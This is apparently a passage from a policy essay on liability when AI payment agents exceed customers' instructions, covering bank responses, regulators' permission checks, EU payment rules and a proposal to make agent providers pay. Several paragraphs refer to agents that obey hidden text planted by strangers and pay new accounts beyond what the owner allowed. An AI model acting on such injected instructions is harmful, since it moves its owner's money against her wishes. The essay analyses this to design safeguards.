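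Banks have a fair complaint that they can see what an AI agent spent but not what the customer allowed it to spend (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Some have responded by refusing to take the risk. Citi, PNC and Citizens have told American customers that customers are responsible for what an outside agent does in their accounts (Digital Royalty, *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026). Royal Bank of Canada has gone further and blocked such agents from its online banking (PYMNTS, *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks*, 2026).

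Making the customer pay spares a bank that did not choose the agent, but it puts the loss on the person least able to prevent it, since an ordinary customer cannot test whether an agent will obey hidden text. Blocking agents prevents these losses at that bank but denies some customers a service they want. Those customers may then hide their agents from the bank by sharing passwords, which would be worse.

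A better answer is to let the bank see what the agent is allowed to do. Singapore's central bank wants banks to check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before moving money, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026). In the invoice example, the bank would have a record that the agent may pay only listed accounts, so it would reject the payment to the new account. The UK's FCA is also planning rules on agents' identity and authority (PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026)).

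The EU may find this harder. Its new text bans banks from verifying the consent a customer gives to a payment initiation service, a licensed company that starts payments from the customer's bank account. The ban stops banks from obstructing their competitors, but it would also stop them from checking the permissions of an agent that worked through such a service. In return, the service must not change the payee or the amount. If it is liable for an unauthorised payment, it must compensate the bank that refunded the customer. When an agent instead logs in with the customer's password, there is no licensed service to take on these duties.

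The agent's provider can often prevent these losses at the lowest cost. Hidden text that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool thousands of others, and the provider can fix them all at once. The provider also knows who its customer is and can keep a record of what the agent read and did. This makes it much easier to prove which model was involved, except when the owner runs an open-weight agent on her own computer.

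Payment Expert's *Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer crisis* (2025) proposes that developers, banks and merchants share responsibility when AI moves money. Fixed shares would weaken each firm's incentive to prevent fraud, as they did in the invented example. It would be better for the AI provider to pay when its agent obeys a stranger's hidden instruction, and for the bank to pay when it lets through a payment that breaks limits it could see. The provider would then have a strong reason to make the agent ask the owner before paying a supplier at new bank details, a check that would take her a few seconds.
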